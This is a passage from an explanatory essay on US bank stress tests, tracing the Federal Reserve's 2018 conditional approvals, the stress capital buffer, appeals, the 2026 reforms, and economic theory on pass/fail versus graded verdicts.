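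JPMorgan's first plan left it with a leverage ratio of 3.9%, so it had to cut its payouts to pass. Goldman Sachs had the same ratio after cutting its payouts, but the Federal Reserve let it pass. Goldman and Morgan Stanley also stayed below the 3% minimum for the supplementary leverage ratio, at 2.7% and 2.6%.

The Federal Reserve had given conditional approvals before, but only because of weaknesses in planning and controls. American Banker's *Tax law upends banks' CCAR stress test scores* pointed out that these were the first given because of a shortage of capital. Goldman and Morgan Stanley had to limit their payouts to the larger of what they had paid over the previous four quarters and their yearly average over the previous eight.

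In the scenario, each of the large trading and processing banks loses its biggest trading partner, which caused a very large loss at State Street. As a condition, the Federal Reserve told State Street to improve how it managed and analysed such exposures, but did not freeze its payouts. This was arguably the lightest of the three conditions, even though State Street was the only one of the 35 banks to finish below the CET1 minimum.

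Deutsche Bank's US unit was far above every capital minimum, but the Federal Reserve rejected its plan because of "widespread and critical deficiencies", including poor data, weak controls and unreliable forecasts of revenues and losses. The Fed had also rejected Deutsche's plans in 2015 and 2016, according to Trefis' *Fed Rejects Deutsche Bank's Capital Plan* (2018). A reader who knew only the verdicts would have thought that Deutsche's unit, rather than State Street, was short of capital.

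### The tax explanation

The Federal Reserve blamed the shortfalls partly on the December 2017 tax law, which cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%. Banks can often use past losses to reduce future tax bills, and they count the expected savings as an asset. At a tax rate of 35%, a past loss of $1 billion saves a bank $350 million. At 21% it saves only $210 million, so the bank has to write down the asset by $140 million. The write-down lowers the bank's capital even though its loans are no riskier.

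The Federal Reserve said that the write-down did not reflect how the banks would perform under stress, because it happened only once. Lower taxes would also raise their profits in later years. A senior official told reporters that the law had passed just before the date of the balance sheets used in the test, which left the banks little time to adjust. The official said the board did not think it appropriate to fail them in those circumstances.

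This argument is reasonable but incomplete. The tax law also made it harder for banks to spread a loss over several tax years, which would worsen their results in every later test. The scenario was tougher too, and on average the fall in banks' CET1 ratios was 33% larger than in 2017, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2018). The Federal Reserve named the tax law as one factor among others and did not say how much of each bank's shortfall was due to the law. State Street's main problem was its exposure to a single trading partner.

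Davis Polk also noted that five of the six shortfalls at the three banks were in leverage ratios. These ratios don't adjust for risk, and regulators intended them only as a backstop to the main capital requirements. If a CET1 ratio of 4.5% had been the sole pass mark, Goldman and Morgan Stanley would have passed with their original plans, but State Street would have failed.

### The phone calls before the announcement

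The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous people familiar with the talks, reported that Federal Reserve officials spoke to Goldman and Morgan Stanley by phone on 21 June. The two banks had hoped to pay out a combined $16 billion. Officials said they would have to halve that to pass outright, but then offered to allow about $13 billion if they accepted a conditional non-objection. These details come from a summary of the Journal's report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *Federal Reserve Helped US Top Banks to Avoid Stress Tests Failure* (2018). The published conditions fit the basic account, since they held both banks to roughly what they had paid before.

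The Federal Reserve and the banks were normally in contact at this stage, because the second chance required it, but the offer was unusual. If the figures are right, the two banks could pay out about $5 billion more by staying below the minimum than by getting above it.

Sherrod Brown, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said on the Senate floor that the Federal Reserve had called the banks and "let them haggle over the test results" (Brown (2018), in *Stress Tests for Banks*). He and Senator Elizabeth Warren then wrote to the Federal Reserve, calling the decision "a gift to the banks". The senators asked why two banks deserved special treatment when the new tax law applied to all 35, according to American Banker's *Fed's Powell has some explaining to do on stress test move*. The obvious answer is that the law reduced some banks' capital more than others', but the Federal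 Reserve would have had a stronger case if it had published the amounts.

Other critics saw favouritism towards American banks. Euromoney's *Sideways* contrasted the treatment of Deutsche with the "brand-new grade" it said officials had invented for Goldman and Morgan Stanley. The grade already existed, although it had not been used for a capital shortfall before, and Deutsche had failed a different assessment. But in 2018 the Federal Reserve did make an exception to the numerical rule, which was supposed to leave no room for judgement, while rejecting Deutsche's plan on the other ground, which depended entirely on judgement.

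The Federal Reserve replied that Goldman and Morgan Stanley faced the same consequences as banks that had failed on capital in the past, which also had to keep to their earlier payouts. Davis Polk agreed, citing the limits on Zions in 2014. On this account, the two banks had the scores of failing banks and faced the same consequences, but received a different verdict.

The reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because the same kind of limit had become much more generous by 2018. In the early years of CCAR, Tarullo recalls, the few banks that fell short even without any payouts could continue the previous year's dividends but kept most of their earnings and so rebuilt their capital. By 2018 Goldman and Morgan Stanley were paying out billions of dollars a year. If a failing bank could repeat last year's payouts while a passing bank had to halve them, these two banks wanted a pass mainly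 to avoid the public embarrassment of failing. The Federal Reserve had now removed most of that embarrassment too.

### Pressure or judgement?

The episode shows that a tester with only two official verdicts can still avoid choosing between them. The Federal Reserve extended a third verdict to cover two of the country's best-known banks, rather than fail them or call them fully healthy. Art Angulo of the consulting firm Promontory Financial told American Banker that the quantitative test had been "pretty much cut-and-dried" and that the new flexibility created a "slippery slope", because other banks could now cite special circumstances of their own. He also suspected, though he called it only a hypothesis, that the Federal Reserve had spared State Street in the same set of results because failing it would have looked inconsistent after sparing the other two.

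Showing that the banks' pressure caused the leniency is much harder. The Federal Reserve had new leaders, Jerome Powell and Randal Quarles, who might have wanted a more flexible test even if no bank had complained. Reuters (2018) reported that analysts and lawyers saw the results as a sign that these leaders were responding to Wall Street's push for more pragmatic supervision. Officials could also have believed their own tax argument. Each of these explanations would have led to the same decision, and we can't tell from an anonymous account of a few phone calls which one mattered most.

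One episode is also not enough to show that a graded result would have reduced the pressure. Without a pass mark, the banks could not have asked the Federal Reserve to avoid the word "fail", but they could still have argued about the tax adjustment, and every tenth of a percentage point might have been worth money to them.

The pass mark did make the leniency easy to see. The Federal Reserve kept the minimums and published the ratios, so anyone could check that 3.4% was less than 4%. Journalists noticed at once, and senators demanded an explanation within two weeks. A European supervisor that softens a bank's Pillar 2 guidance faces no such scrutiny, because outsiders usually don't know the figure. Michael Barr, then a law professor, told American Banker that the important thing was for the Federal Reserve to be transparent about whatever it had done.

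Shares in both Goldman and Morgan Stanley rose in early trading the day after the conditional approvals, according to Bloomberg's *Fed stress test slaps Wall Street titans, unleashes record payout* (2018). This may be weak evidence that investors were unconcerned by the new verdict, since several analysts had already expected modest payouts from the two banks, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Fed Stress Tests Force 6 U.S. Banks to Scale Back* (2018).

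### The end of the qualitative objection

The Federal Reserve began to scale back qualitative objections before the 2018 results. In early 2017 it exempted banks with less than $250 billion in assets, unless they were especially complex or important to the financial system. After that change, 18 of the 35 banks in the 2018 test could still receive a qualitative objection.

On 5 March 2019 the board voted 4 to 1 to go further, with Governor Lael Brainard against, according to the Federal Reserve's *Board Votes 2019* (2019). A bank that had been through four yearly reviews in a row and passed the fourth would no longer face qualitative objections. This immediately exempted 13 of the 18 banks in the 2019 test. The other five, all US units of foreign banks, were newer to CCAR, and most would have their fourth review in 2020. From 2021 the Federal Reserve could make a qualitative objection only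 to a bank that had failed its fourth review and had not passed since.

The Federal Reserve's *Amendments to the Capital Plan Rule* (2019) gives the reasons for the change. The objections were originally meant to give banks a strong incentive to fix the serious weaknesses that the financial crisis had exposed. By 2018 most banks met the Federal Reserve's expectations for capital planning or came close. The largest had added more than $700 billion of common equity since 2009, and supervisors were increasingly assessing capital planning as part of their regular work.

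Several commenters also argued that judgements about a bank's planning belonged in ordinary supervision, and that an unexpected public objection could cause a harmful market reaction. The same fear of publicity had divided the Federal Reserve's staff when CCAR began, but it now applied to a verdict that outsiders could not predict from a bank's ratios.

Two commenters wanted to keep the qualitative objection. One argued that it helped to ensure the integrity of the data that banks use in their stress tests, which also affects how reliable the quantitative results are. Brown had said the previous summer that the list of banks that had failed on qualitative grounds was a reason to keep this part of the test. Marcus Stanley, policy director of the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, warned that banks could now pay out capital even if supervisors found dangerous shortcomings in their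 data and risk management (Americans for Financial Reform's *Fed Deregulation Of Bank Capital Distributions Increases Risks To The Public* (2019)).

Stanley's warning was a little too strong, because supervisors still had other powers to restrict a weak bank. But the Federal Reserve's main argument does not show that banks would keep up their standards without the threat of a public rejection, because they had improved while under that threat. The Federal Reserve seems to have thought the threat was useful, since it kept the threat in place for the newest banks to give them more time to improve. Its 2018 report also found that many banks' internal controls still fell short of expectations.

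The Federal Reserve (2019) said it would still examine every bank's capital planning rigorously, and that a bank with weak practices could get a poor supervisory rating and possibly face an enforcement action. A new rating system for large banks, adopted in November 2018, included a four-grade rating for capital planning. Supervisors keep such ratings confidential, so the qualitative verdict changed from a public pass or fail to a private grade. Supervisors could now tell a bank that it was slightly below standard without announcing a failure, but investors would usually learn of a problem only if it led to a public enforcement action.

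In June 2019, the Federal Reserve (2019) objected to no capital plans, although Deutsche's US unit could still have received a qualitative objection. It gave Credit Suisse's US unit a conditional non-objection, requiring it to fix weaknesses in its capital planning by 27 October. RegReport's *18 banks clear CCAR without objection* (2019) reported that, until then, the unit could pay out no more than the Federal Reserve had authorised the year before.

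The March 2019 rule left the quantitative objection in place, so all 18 banks in that year's test could still fail for lack of capital. In April 2018, the Federal Reserve had proposed replacing the quantitative objection with the stress capital buffer. In the same document, it had only asked for views on whether to end the qualitative objection. It then addressed the qualitative objection first, in the separate 2019 rule, and kept the quantitative objection until it adopted the buffer in March 2020.

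## How the Federal Reserve turned test results into a capital requirement

On 4 March 2020, the Federal Reserve adopted the stress capital buffer, which replaced the quantitative objection in CCAR. It also replaced a fixed buffer of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, which large banks had to hold on top of their minimum ratios whatever their test results. A bank that does badly now has to hold more capital for the following year instead of failing the test, and the amount is public.

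Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve Finalizes Stress Capital Buffer*, a law firm's memo to clients, points out that the new buffer also applies every day. Under CCAR, a bank had to show that it had enough capital at one point in the year and could let its capital decline somewhat between tests.

### The formula

The Federal Reserve's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020) sets out the calculation:

Stress capital buffer = fall in the CET1 ratio under stress + four quarters of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets, with a floor of 2.5%

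The fall is measured from the bank's starting ratio to its lowest projected ratio in the adverse scenario. Here is the sum for two invented banks, Birch and Cedar:

| | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Starting CET1 ratio | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Lowest ratio under stress | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Fall | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Planned dividends | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Sum | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Stress capital buffer | 4.0% | 2.5% |
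| Minimum CET1 ratio plus buffer | 8.5% | 7.0% |

Both banks have far more capital than they need. The eight US banks that matter most to the global financial system must also meet a surcharge on top of the figures in the last row.

The formula counts the dividends a bank plans to pay in the year when the buffer will apply, from October to September. The Federal Reserve included them because large banks had kept paying dividends at nearly the old rate through 2008, according to a staff memo by Gibson, Ryu and colleagues (2020), *Draft final rule regarding the stress capital buffer*. The Federal Reserve left out share buybacks, although CCAR had assumed that a bank would continue both dividends and buybacks for all nine quarters of the scenario.

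This made a big difference to some banks. Suppose Birch plans to buy back shares worth 0.8% of its risk-weighted assets each year, on top of its dividends, and reaches its lowest ratio after two years. Under CCAR, it would have paid out 2.4% by then, so it would have needed a starting ratio of 4.5% + 3.6% + 2.4%, or 10.5%, to pass. Under the new rule, it needs 8.5%. But the new rule also counts the surcharge that applies to eight of the banks, which CCAR did not. If Birch is one of those eight and its surcharge is 2.5%, it now needs 11.0%.

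Banks still get a version of CCAR's second chance. After a bank learns its buffer, it has two business days to change its planned payouts, and can now raise them as well as cut them. If Birch halves its planned dividend, its buffer falls to 3.8%. Any increase in the dividend raises the buffer by the same amount, so Birch can decide whether a higher dividend is worth the extra capital.

The Federal Reserve dropped a similar buffer for the leverage ratio from its 2018 proposal after some commenters objected. Under the new rule, the 2018 shortfalls at Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley would have had no consequence.

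### What the floor hides

Cedar's sum is 1.7%, but its buffer would be the same if the sum were 0.5% or 2.4%. The Federal Reserve applied its formula to the results of the 2013 to 2019 tests and estimated that about half would have produced a buffer above 2.5%. The rest would all have produced a buffer of 2.5%, however much their scores differed.

The floor therefore lets stronger banks take some extra risk without needing a larger buffer. Cedar could raise its dividends by 0.8% of its risk-weighted assets, or move into loans that lose more in a recession, and its buffer would stay the same. Cedar also has little reason to argue with the Federal Reserve about a few tenths of a point in its projected losses, while Birch does because each tenth changes its requirement. Pressure on the Federal Reserve should come mainly from banks above the floor, and Barr says that banks with a lot of trading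 have routinely been among them.

The Federal Reserve publishes banks' projected ratios, so readers can still see the differences between banks at the floor. But the share of banks at the floor depends on the test. In the 2026 test, the large banks' combined ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points. A bank with that result would be above the floor only if its planned dividends exceeded 0.9% of its risk-weighted assets. So when results are mild, the stress capital buffer works much like the flat buffer it replaced.

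### What happens when a bank dips into its buffer

A bank whose ratio falls into its buffer can pay out only part of its recent income in dividends, buybacks and discretionary bonuses. The limit tightens in four steps, one for each quarter of the buffer. Suppose Birch has $250 billion of risk-weighted assets, earns $750 million a quarter and normally pays all of it to shareholders:

| Birch's CET1 ratio | Share of income it can pay out | Maximum payout in the quarter |
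|---|---|---|
| Above 8.5% | No limit | No limit |
| Above 7.5%, up to 8.5% | 60% | $450 million |
| Above 6.5%, up to 7.5% | 40% | $300 million |
| Above 5.5%, up to 6.5% | 20% | $150 million |
| 5.5% or lower | 0% | Nothing |

The 2018 proposal would have made the steps much more abrupt. It measured a bank's income as its earnings over the past year minus anything the bank had already paid out. Birch pays out everything it earns, so its income on this measure would be zero, as would 60% of that income. A bad test result that raised Birch's buffer even slightly above its current capital could therefore stop its dividend altogether.

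Several commenters pointed this out. In the final rule, the Federal Reserve used average quarterly income, without subtracting payouts, for the part of the buffer above 2.5%. When the pandemic hit later that month, US regulators let banks use the same measure for the rest of the buffer.

The rule also means that, in most cases, a bank no longer needs the Federal Reserve's permission to pay out more than it planned. It has to stay within the limits and report the extra payments within 15 days. It also reports its buffer and any payout limit in its public quarterly accounts, so investors can find out that a bank has dipped into its buffer without the Federal Reserve announcing that the bank has failed.

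In June 2020, before the first buffers took effect, the Federal Reserve suspended most buybacks by large banks and capped their dividends instead of relying on the automatic limits. It did so because it could not tell how much economic damage the pandemic would do. These restrictions applied to strong and weak banks alike.

### Did the new rule lower capital?

The rule reduced the number of capital requirements for large banks from 13 to 8. Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that it simplified the system while keeping capital requirements strong (Quarles (2020), in *Statement by Vice Chair for Supervision Quarles*). Governor Lael Brainard, an early supporter of the idea, voted against the final version, writing that it "gives a green light for large banks to reduce their capital buffers materially" (Brainard (2020), in *Statement by Governor Brainard*).

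Their estimates look incompatible:

| Estimated change | Federal Reserve's average, 2013 to 2019 | Brainard's estimate for early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Required CET1 capital | Up $11 billion (1%) | Down $60 billion (5%) |
| Required Tier 1 capital | Down $49 billion (4%) | Down about $100 billion (7%) |
| CET1 capital banks actually have | No estimate | Down as much as $120 billion (10%) |

Much of the gap comes from the choice of years. The old test subtracted all planned payouts, which were low in 2013 and high by 2019, so dropping most of them from the calculation made a much bigger difference at the end of the period. The Federal Reserve's estimates for individual years ranged from a $59 billion decrease in required CET1 capital to a $78 billion increase. For Tier 1 capital, the largest decrease was $102 billion. Brainard's figures nearly match the largest decreases for CET1 and Tier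 1, so she was probably using the most recent test.

The average is a fair way to judge a permanent rule, but Brainard was right that banks would start from 2020, after several years of paying out more than they earned. Unlike the official estimate, she also counted cuts to the capital that banks keep above their requirements in case of a bad surprise. Many large banks had told shareholders that they would reduce this margin, and Brainard expected it to fall from almost 2.5% of risk-weighted assets to just above 1%.

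The averages also combine two groups of banks whose requirements moved in opposite directions. Required CET1 capital rose by an estimated $46 billion, or 7%, at the eight banks with a surcharge and fell by $35 billion, or 10%, at the others. Because the 2020 reform changed how much capital different banks needed, we can't treat it as only a change of format.

### Appeals replace phone calls

A bank that wants a smaller buffer has 15 days to ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider. It has to explain why in writing and can request an informal hearing, and the Federal Reserve normally replies within 30 days. CCAR had a similar process for contesting objections, but a bank can now contest the size of its buffer without having failed the test.

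Five banks, including Goldman Sachs and Capital One, appealed in the first year, and the Federal Reserve turned them all down. Goldman appealed again in 2024 and won a reduction from 6.4% to 6.2%, after the Federal Reserve changed how it treated some of the bank's past expenses. In September 2025 Morgan Stanley won a larger reduction, from 5.1% to 4.3%, which lowered its required capital by roughly $4 billion.

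One reading of these decisions is that the banks were right. A model built for all large banks will misjudge some of them, and a bank knows its own accounts better than the Federal Reserve does. The process was also more orderly than the reported phone calls before the 2018 results, because it now had a deadline and the Federal Reserve announced the outcome.

But a bank has no reason to appeal when the model underestimates its losses. If the model's errors run in both directions and banks report only those that raise their requirements, appeals will lower requirements on average even if every successful appeal is correct. Michael Barr supported Morgan Stanley's reduction but said he looked forward to seeing the board adjust requirements "when they are too low, as well as when they are too high", according to American Banker's *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement*.

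### Hedging against the test

A bank can also reduce its requirement by changing its balance sheet in ways that help in the test but not in a real recession. Barr's main example is the "macro hedge". In the late 2010s, some banks began buying financial contracts that would pay out in a very deep recession like the one in the adverse scenario. Investors sold this protection cheaply because they thought such a recession extremely unlikely.

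Suppose Birch buys six months of protection that would pay $2.5 billion if share prices fell by half. The scenario includes such a fall, so the payment reduces the drop in Birch's capital ratio by one percentage point. Its buffer shrinks from 4.0% to 3.0%, which lowers its required capital by $2.5 billion for a year.

If share prices halve within six months, the hedge works. But a recession can take longer to develop, and Birch would then have to renew the contract after the danger had become obvious and the price had soared. Barr says macro hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars without being credible protection. Supervisors eventually dealt with these hedges.

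Banks started using macro hedges before the stress capital buffer existed, so the graded requirement did not create the practice. Under CCAR, a hedge that reduced a bank's projected loss already let the bank pay more to shareholders and still finish above the minimum. But a strong bank with modest payout plans had little to gain from one. The new formula gives every bank above the floor a reason to hedge.

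### The lawsuit of December 2024

In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would overhaul the test, and bank trade associations sued it the same month. They argued that parts of the test were opaque and that the Federal Reserve should publish its models and scenarios for public comment.

US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule for public comment before they make it binding. The Federal Reserve did this in 2018 for the stress capital buffer formula, but not for the models and scenarios that mostly determine the result. The banks argue that these are part of the rule because they determine how much capital a bank must have by law.

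Banks could have made a similar argument about CCAR, since an objection from the Federal Reserve also restricted their payouts. The formula strengthened their case by turning a model's output directly into a legal requirement. Another reason for the timing was that the Supreme Court had told judges in June 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, which made it easier to challenge regulators in general.

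Banks also had the practical complaint that their requirements fluctuated too much. Goldman's buffer dropped from 6.2% to 3.4% in 2025, which cut its required capital by roughly $20 billion. A bank that has seen such a fall has to allow for a similar rise, so it might keep extra capital idle or turn away loans that it would otherwise make.

The Federal Reserve had defended some of this movement in 2020, saying that risk-based requirements should change when banks or the economy change, and that the test was supposed to pick up new dangers. It also said it was still weighing whether to publish scenarios for comment. Publishing them would make the test more transparent, but banks might adjust their balance sheets to look better in the test, and the test might respond more slowly to new risks. Barr raised nearly the same objections five years later.

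### Averaging and disclosure

In April 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed to set each bank's buffer from the average of its last two test results. In October it proposed to publish the models and seek comment on them and on the scenarios. Michelle Bowman, by then the vice chair for supervision, led the reforms. According to ABA Banking Journal, she described that year's capital requirements as part of "a period of transition". She wanted to finish the averaging rule so that the board could issue new requirements.

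If one year's test gives Birch a buffer of 4.0% and the next gives 6.0%, averaging the two makes the second buffer 5.0%. If the 6.0% was a fluke and the third test gives 4.0% again, Birch has avoided a needless jump to 6.0%, and its buffer stays at 5.0%. But if Birch has become riskier and the third test also gives 6.0%, it has had too little capital for a year. Adriana Kugler, then a governor, voted for the proposal but warned that it would base banks' requirements partly on outdated information about their balance sheets (American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*).

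In *Smoothing the Stress Test*, the Levy Economics Institute points out that averaging would currently be slightly stricter than using the latest test alone, because results have been improving. The banks' combined ratio fell by 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test and by 1.6 in the 2026 test. Averaging would become a problem when the trend reversed, because requirements would then rise more slowly than risk.

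The institute is more concerned about the test itself. The institute attributes the improvement to higher projected revenues, helped by high interest rates, not to lower losses. High rates also reduce the market value of a bank's existing fixed-rate assets, but capital ratios often don't show this until the bank has to sell them. In the test's scenario, the Federal Reserve cuts rates when unemployment rises, so the test leaves out a recession in which inflation keeps rates high. Neither a smoother requirement nor a return to pass or fail would help with these problems.

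### A test that changed no requirement

In February 2026 the board voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027, by which time it would have received public feedback on its models. Bowman said the feedback would make the models fairer and more effective and "improve our accountability to the public" (RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026)).

Barr voted against the freeze, objecting that it left buffers at "outdated levels" when the rules called for new ones based on the 2026 test (Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*). He had warned that public comment would make the test stagnate, and argued that this was already happening. His point about outdated levels is hard to dispute. The 2025 test used banks' end-of-2024 accounts, so by the end of 2026 the requirements would rest on two-year-old balance sheets. But the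 freeze is temporary, and we won't know whether the new process is slow until the Federal Reserve has used it a few times.

The Federal Reserve also published its 2026 scenario for comment before making it final. Another governor, who supported the freeze, acknowledged that early publication could encourage banks to adjust their balance sheets to reduce their projected losses. She thought the freeze reduced this danger that year, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. The test couldn't change a bank's capital requirement while the freeze was in place, so banks had little to gain from such adjustments.

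The June results showed the smallest fall in the banks' combined capital ratio since the 2020 reform, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). For that year, the Federal Reserve had almost completely separated the results from the capital requirements. It is hard to learn much from this as an experiment, because the Federal Reserve changed its models at the same time, which Barr said made the test less severe, and because banks knew that their results would count again later.

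Large banks soon announced shareholder payouts that broke the record set in 2019, according to Bao (鲍) in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* ("Fed passes stress test reform by 6 to 1"), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The new results could not have lowered any bank's requirement, but they might have reassured managers and investors that the banks could afford to pay out more.

### The rules of September 2026

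The board approved the final rules by 6 votes to 1, with Barr against, and announced them on 30 September 2026. Jerome Powell, no longer chair but still a governor, was in the majority, according to the voting record of the Federal Reserve (2026). The rules are close to the 2025 proposals:

- **Public comment.** The Federal Reserve will seek comment every year on its scenarios and on any major changes to its models.
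- **Trading losses.** Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year. The one that causes the larger loss will count.
- **Averaging.** From 2028, the Federal Reserve will average each bank's two most recent results. It is waiting until then so that the average includes only models that have been through public comment.

The Federal Reserve expects the rules to roughly halve year-to-year changes in capital requirements without materially changing total capital. Using two market shocks should also make narrow hedges less useful, since a bank hedged against one could still lose heavily in the other.

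Bao reports that Bowman defended the reforms as a way to keep the test transparent, detailed and sensitive to risk. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, two of the main industry groups, said public participation would make the test more accurate and help banks plan their capital carefully.

The banks' case is strongest on accountability. A mistake in the Federal Reserve's models can cost a bank billions of dollars, and the bank can't easily find the mistake without seeing the model. The successful appeals by Goldman and Morgan Stanley suggest that such mistakes happen. Outside experts might also find places where the models underestimate losses, which no bank would report.

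Barr replies that banks already receive a lot of information about the models each year, and that the Federal Reserve phases in major changes over two years. In his view, full disclosure would be like "handing out the questions to the test in advance". He expects banks to move into assets whose risks the models underestimate. If they all choose the same ones, the test could make a crisis more likely. Banks might also spend less on their own risk management and keep less capital above their requirements.

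He also worries that the models will become rigid. Changing them will take longer if each major change needs a round of comments, and new risks may emerge in the meantime. He cites the old stress test of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a warning. He expects the comments to be one-sided, because banks will object only to whatever raises their requirements. Over time, this could become a "one-way ratchet" that lowers requirements.

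The 2020 rule offers a small test of this last prediction. The Federal Reserve received 26 comment letters on its 2018 proposal, from public interest groups as well as banks. It then made four changes in the banks' favor before issuing the final rule. It dropped the leverage buffer, softened the payout limits, stopped requiring permission for extra payouts and let banks raise their planned payouts after seeing their results. The comments seem to have moved the rule toward what the banks wanted, but the Federal Reserve refused other industry requests, including taking dividends out of the formula and reducing the overlap with the surcharge.

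### Separating the test from the requirement

Barr would rather stop using the test to set the buffer. The Federal Reserve would still run it every year and publish each bank's results, but ordinary regulations would determine how much capital each bank needs. Daniel Tarullo and Christopher Appel have also argued for separating the test from capital requirements. Appel, now at the campaign group Better Markets, was one of the Federal Reserve staff who signed the 2020 memo recommending the stress capital buffer. Bao reports that Appel called the test an increasingly hollow way to set capital requirements and wanted supervisors to use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

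Under Barr's plan, most banks without a surcharge would have a fixed buffer of 2.5%. Many are already at that floor, so little would change for them. The largest trading banks would need a new requirement linked to their trading risks, to replace the capital the test now makes them hold. If later tests showed the fixed requirements were too low or too high, the Federal Reserve could propose a change and seek comment.

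If the models no longer set a binding requirement, the Federal Reserve could change them quickly and try several scenarios in the same year. Barr argues that the legal case for publishing the models would also disappear. Banks would have less to gain from studying the test for loopholes. The Federal Reserve has already run extra scenarios with no effect on requirements, including one that combined high inflation with a weak economy and others in which large non-bank firms failed.

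Barr accepts that a general rule would fit each bank less well. Two banks with similar assets on paper might do very differently in a recession, and the rule would often treat them the same. He would let the board impose an individual requirement in exceptional cases, but a bank facing one would want to know which model had produced it and how to challenge it. The dispute about secret models could then start again over fewer banks, with more room for judgement than the present formula allows.

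Separation would also move some of the lobbying from the test to the general rules. Those rules change less often and are public, so a concession to banks might be easier to spot. But banks' managers might pay less attention to a test with no automatic consequence. Barr is relying on supervisors working in private, and on published results, to keep up the pressure on banks.

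## When theory favours a pass/fail verdict and when it favours a graded one

A bank's capital ratio is at least as useful to a potential lender as a pass/fail verdict calculated from it, because the lender can work out the verdict from the ratio and the pass mark. Yet in many economic models, the tester does best by publishing only two results. In most of these models, the tester has a goal other than informing lenders, such as preventing a run. In others, the format affects who takes the test or how much research investors do themselves.

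### What a verdict leaves out

One report is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce it from the other alone, by merging results or adding random noise. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that every reader does at least as well with the original report as with the garbling, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever they stand to gain or lose. He also proved the converse, that if every possible reader does at least as well with one report as with another, the second must be a garbling of the first. Economists call this ranking Blackwell's ordering. A pass/fail verdict is a garbling of the capital ratio because it merges all ratios above the mark into one result and all those below it into another.

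The loss is easiest to see with two investors who need different levels of safety. Suppose three banks, Elm, Fir and Hazel, end the adverse scenario with capital ratios of 5%, 7% and 9%. Investors know the three ratios but not which bank has which. A bond fund requires a ratio of at least 6%, and an insurer requires at least 8%. Each earns $2 million by lending to a bank that meets its standard and loses $3 million by lending to one that doesn't.

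| What the tester publishes | Bond fund's profit | Insurer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank's ratio | $4 million | $2 million |
| A verdict with a pass mark of 6% | $4 million | $0 |
| A verdict with a pass mark of 8% | $2 million | $2 million |

With a pass mark of 6%, Fir and Hazel both pass. The insurer wants to lend only to Hazel but can't tell the two apart, and lending to both would lose it $1 million overall, so it lends to neither. With a pass mark of 8%, Elm and Fir both fail, and the bond fund has the same problem with them. Either mark costs one investor $2 million. If both investors had the same standard, a pass mark set at that standard would cost them nothing.

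Blackwell's ordering applies only to verdicts that the tester calculates from the score. The Federal Reserve's qualitative objections didn't depend on a bank's capital ratio, so investors could learn something new from them. The ordering also assumes that the score is the same under both formats and that readers aren't affected by other people reading the report. Most arguments for a pass/fail verdict depend on one of these assumptions being false.

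### Why a tester might still choose two results

A tester may care more about what investors do than about how much they know. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, study a sender who decides in advance what a test will reveal and must report the result truthfully. Their example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that revealed the whole truth would lead her to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but she still convicts because half of the defendants it implicates are guilty, which is just enough to meet her standard.

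The same calculation works for a stress test. Suppose 45 of 100 banks are sound and 55 are weak, and investors can't tell them apart. An investor again earns $2 million by lending to a sound bank and loses $3 million by lending to a weak one, so it lends only if a bank is at least 60% likely to be sound. The tester wants as many banks as possible to get funding, perhaps because the collapse of even a weak bank would hurt the economy.

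| Test | Banks that pass | Banks that get funding | Investors' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | None | 0 | $0 |
| Full disclosure | 45 sound | 45 | $90 million |
| Best test for funding | 45 sound, 30 weak | 75 | $0 |
| A test that every bank passes | 45 sound, 55 weak | 0 | $0 |

The best test for funding passes every sound bank and about 55% of the weak ones. Of the 75 banks that pass, 45 are sound, which is exactly 60%. The tester can't pass any more banks, because at least 60% of the passing group has to be sound and there are only 45 sound banks.

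Investors aren't fooled by this test, because they know that 30 of the 75 passing banks are weak. A pass raises their estimate that a bank is sound from 45% to 60%, and a fail lowers it to zero. Averaged over all 100 banks, the estimate is still 45%, as it has to be for anyone who reasons correctly from the evidence, but the tester can choose how it varies between banks. Full disclosure would make investors 100% sure about the sound banks, when 60% is enough for them to invest. The best test for funding therefore passes some weak banks along with the sound ones, which lowers the estimate for passing banks to 60%. Investors only break even under this test, whereas they would have made $90 million under full disclosure.

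Two messages are enough here because investors have only two options. Suppose the tester used three grades, and investors lent to banks graded A or B but not C. Investors must think that A banks and B banks are each at least 60% likely to be sound. If the tester merges those two grades into a pass, a passing bank is still at least 60% likely to be sound, so investors still lend to all of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. If investors could also choose to lend at a higher interest rate, a third grade might be useful.

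The tester in this example makes the test lenient on purpose. Every bank that fails is weak, but so are 40% of those that pass. Having only two results doesn't cause the leniency, since full disclosure here also has only two. If banks had a range of capital ratios, the tester could get the same effect by setting the pass mark below the level that investors consider sound and keeping the ratios secret. If the ratios were public, investors would pick out the 30 weak banks that passed and refuse to lend to them. European and US supervisors published the ratios, so their verdicts could have worked this way only on investors who didn't look at the tables.

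The case for disclosing anything also depends on how healthy the banks are. If 70 of the 100 banks were sound, investors would lend to all of them without a test, and full disclosure would cut the number that get funding to 70.

### Banks that insure each other

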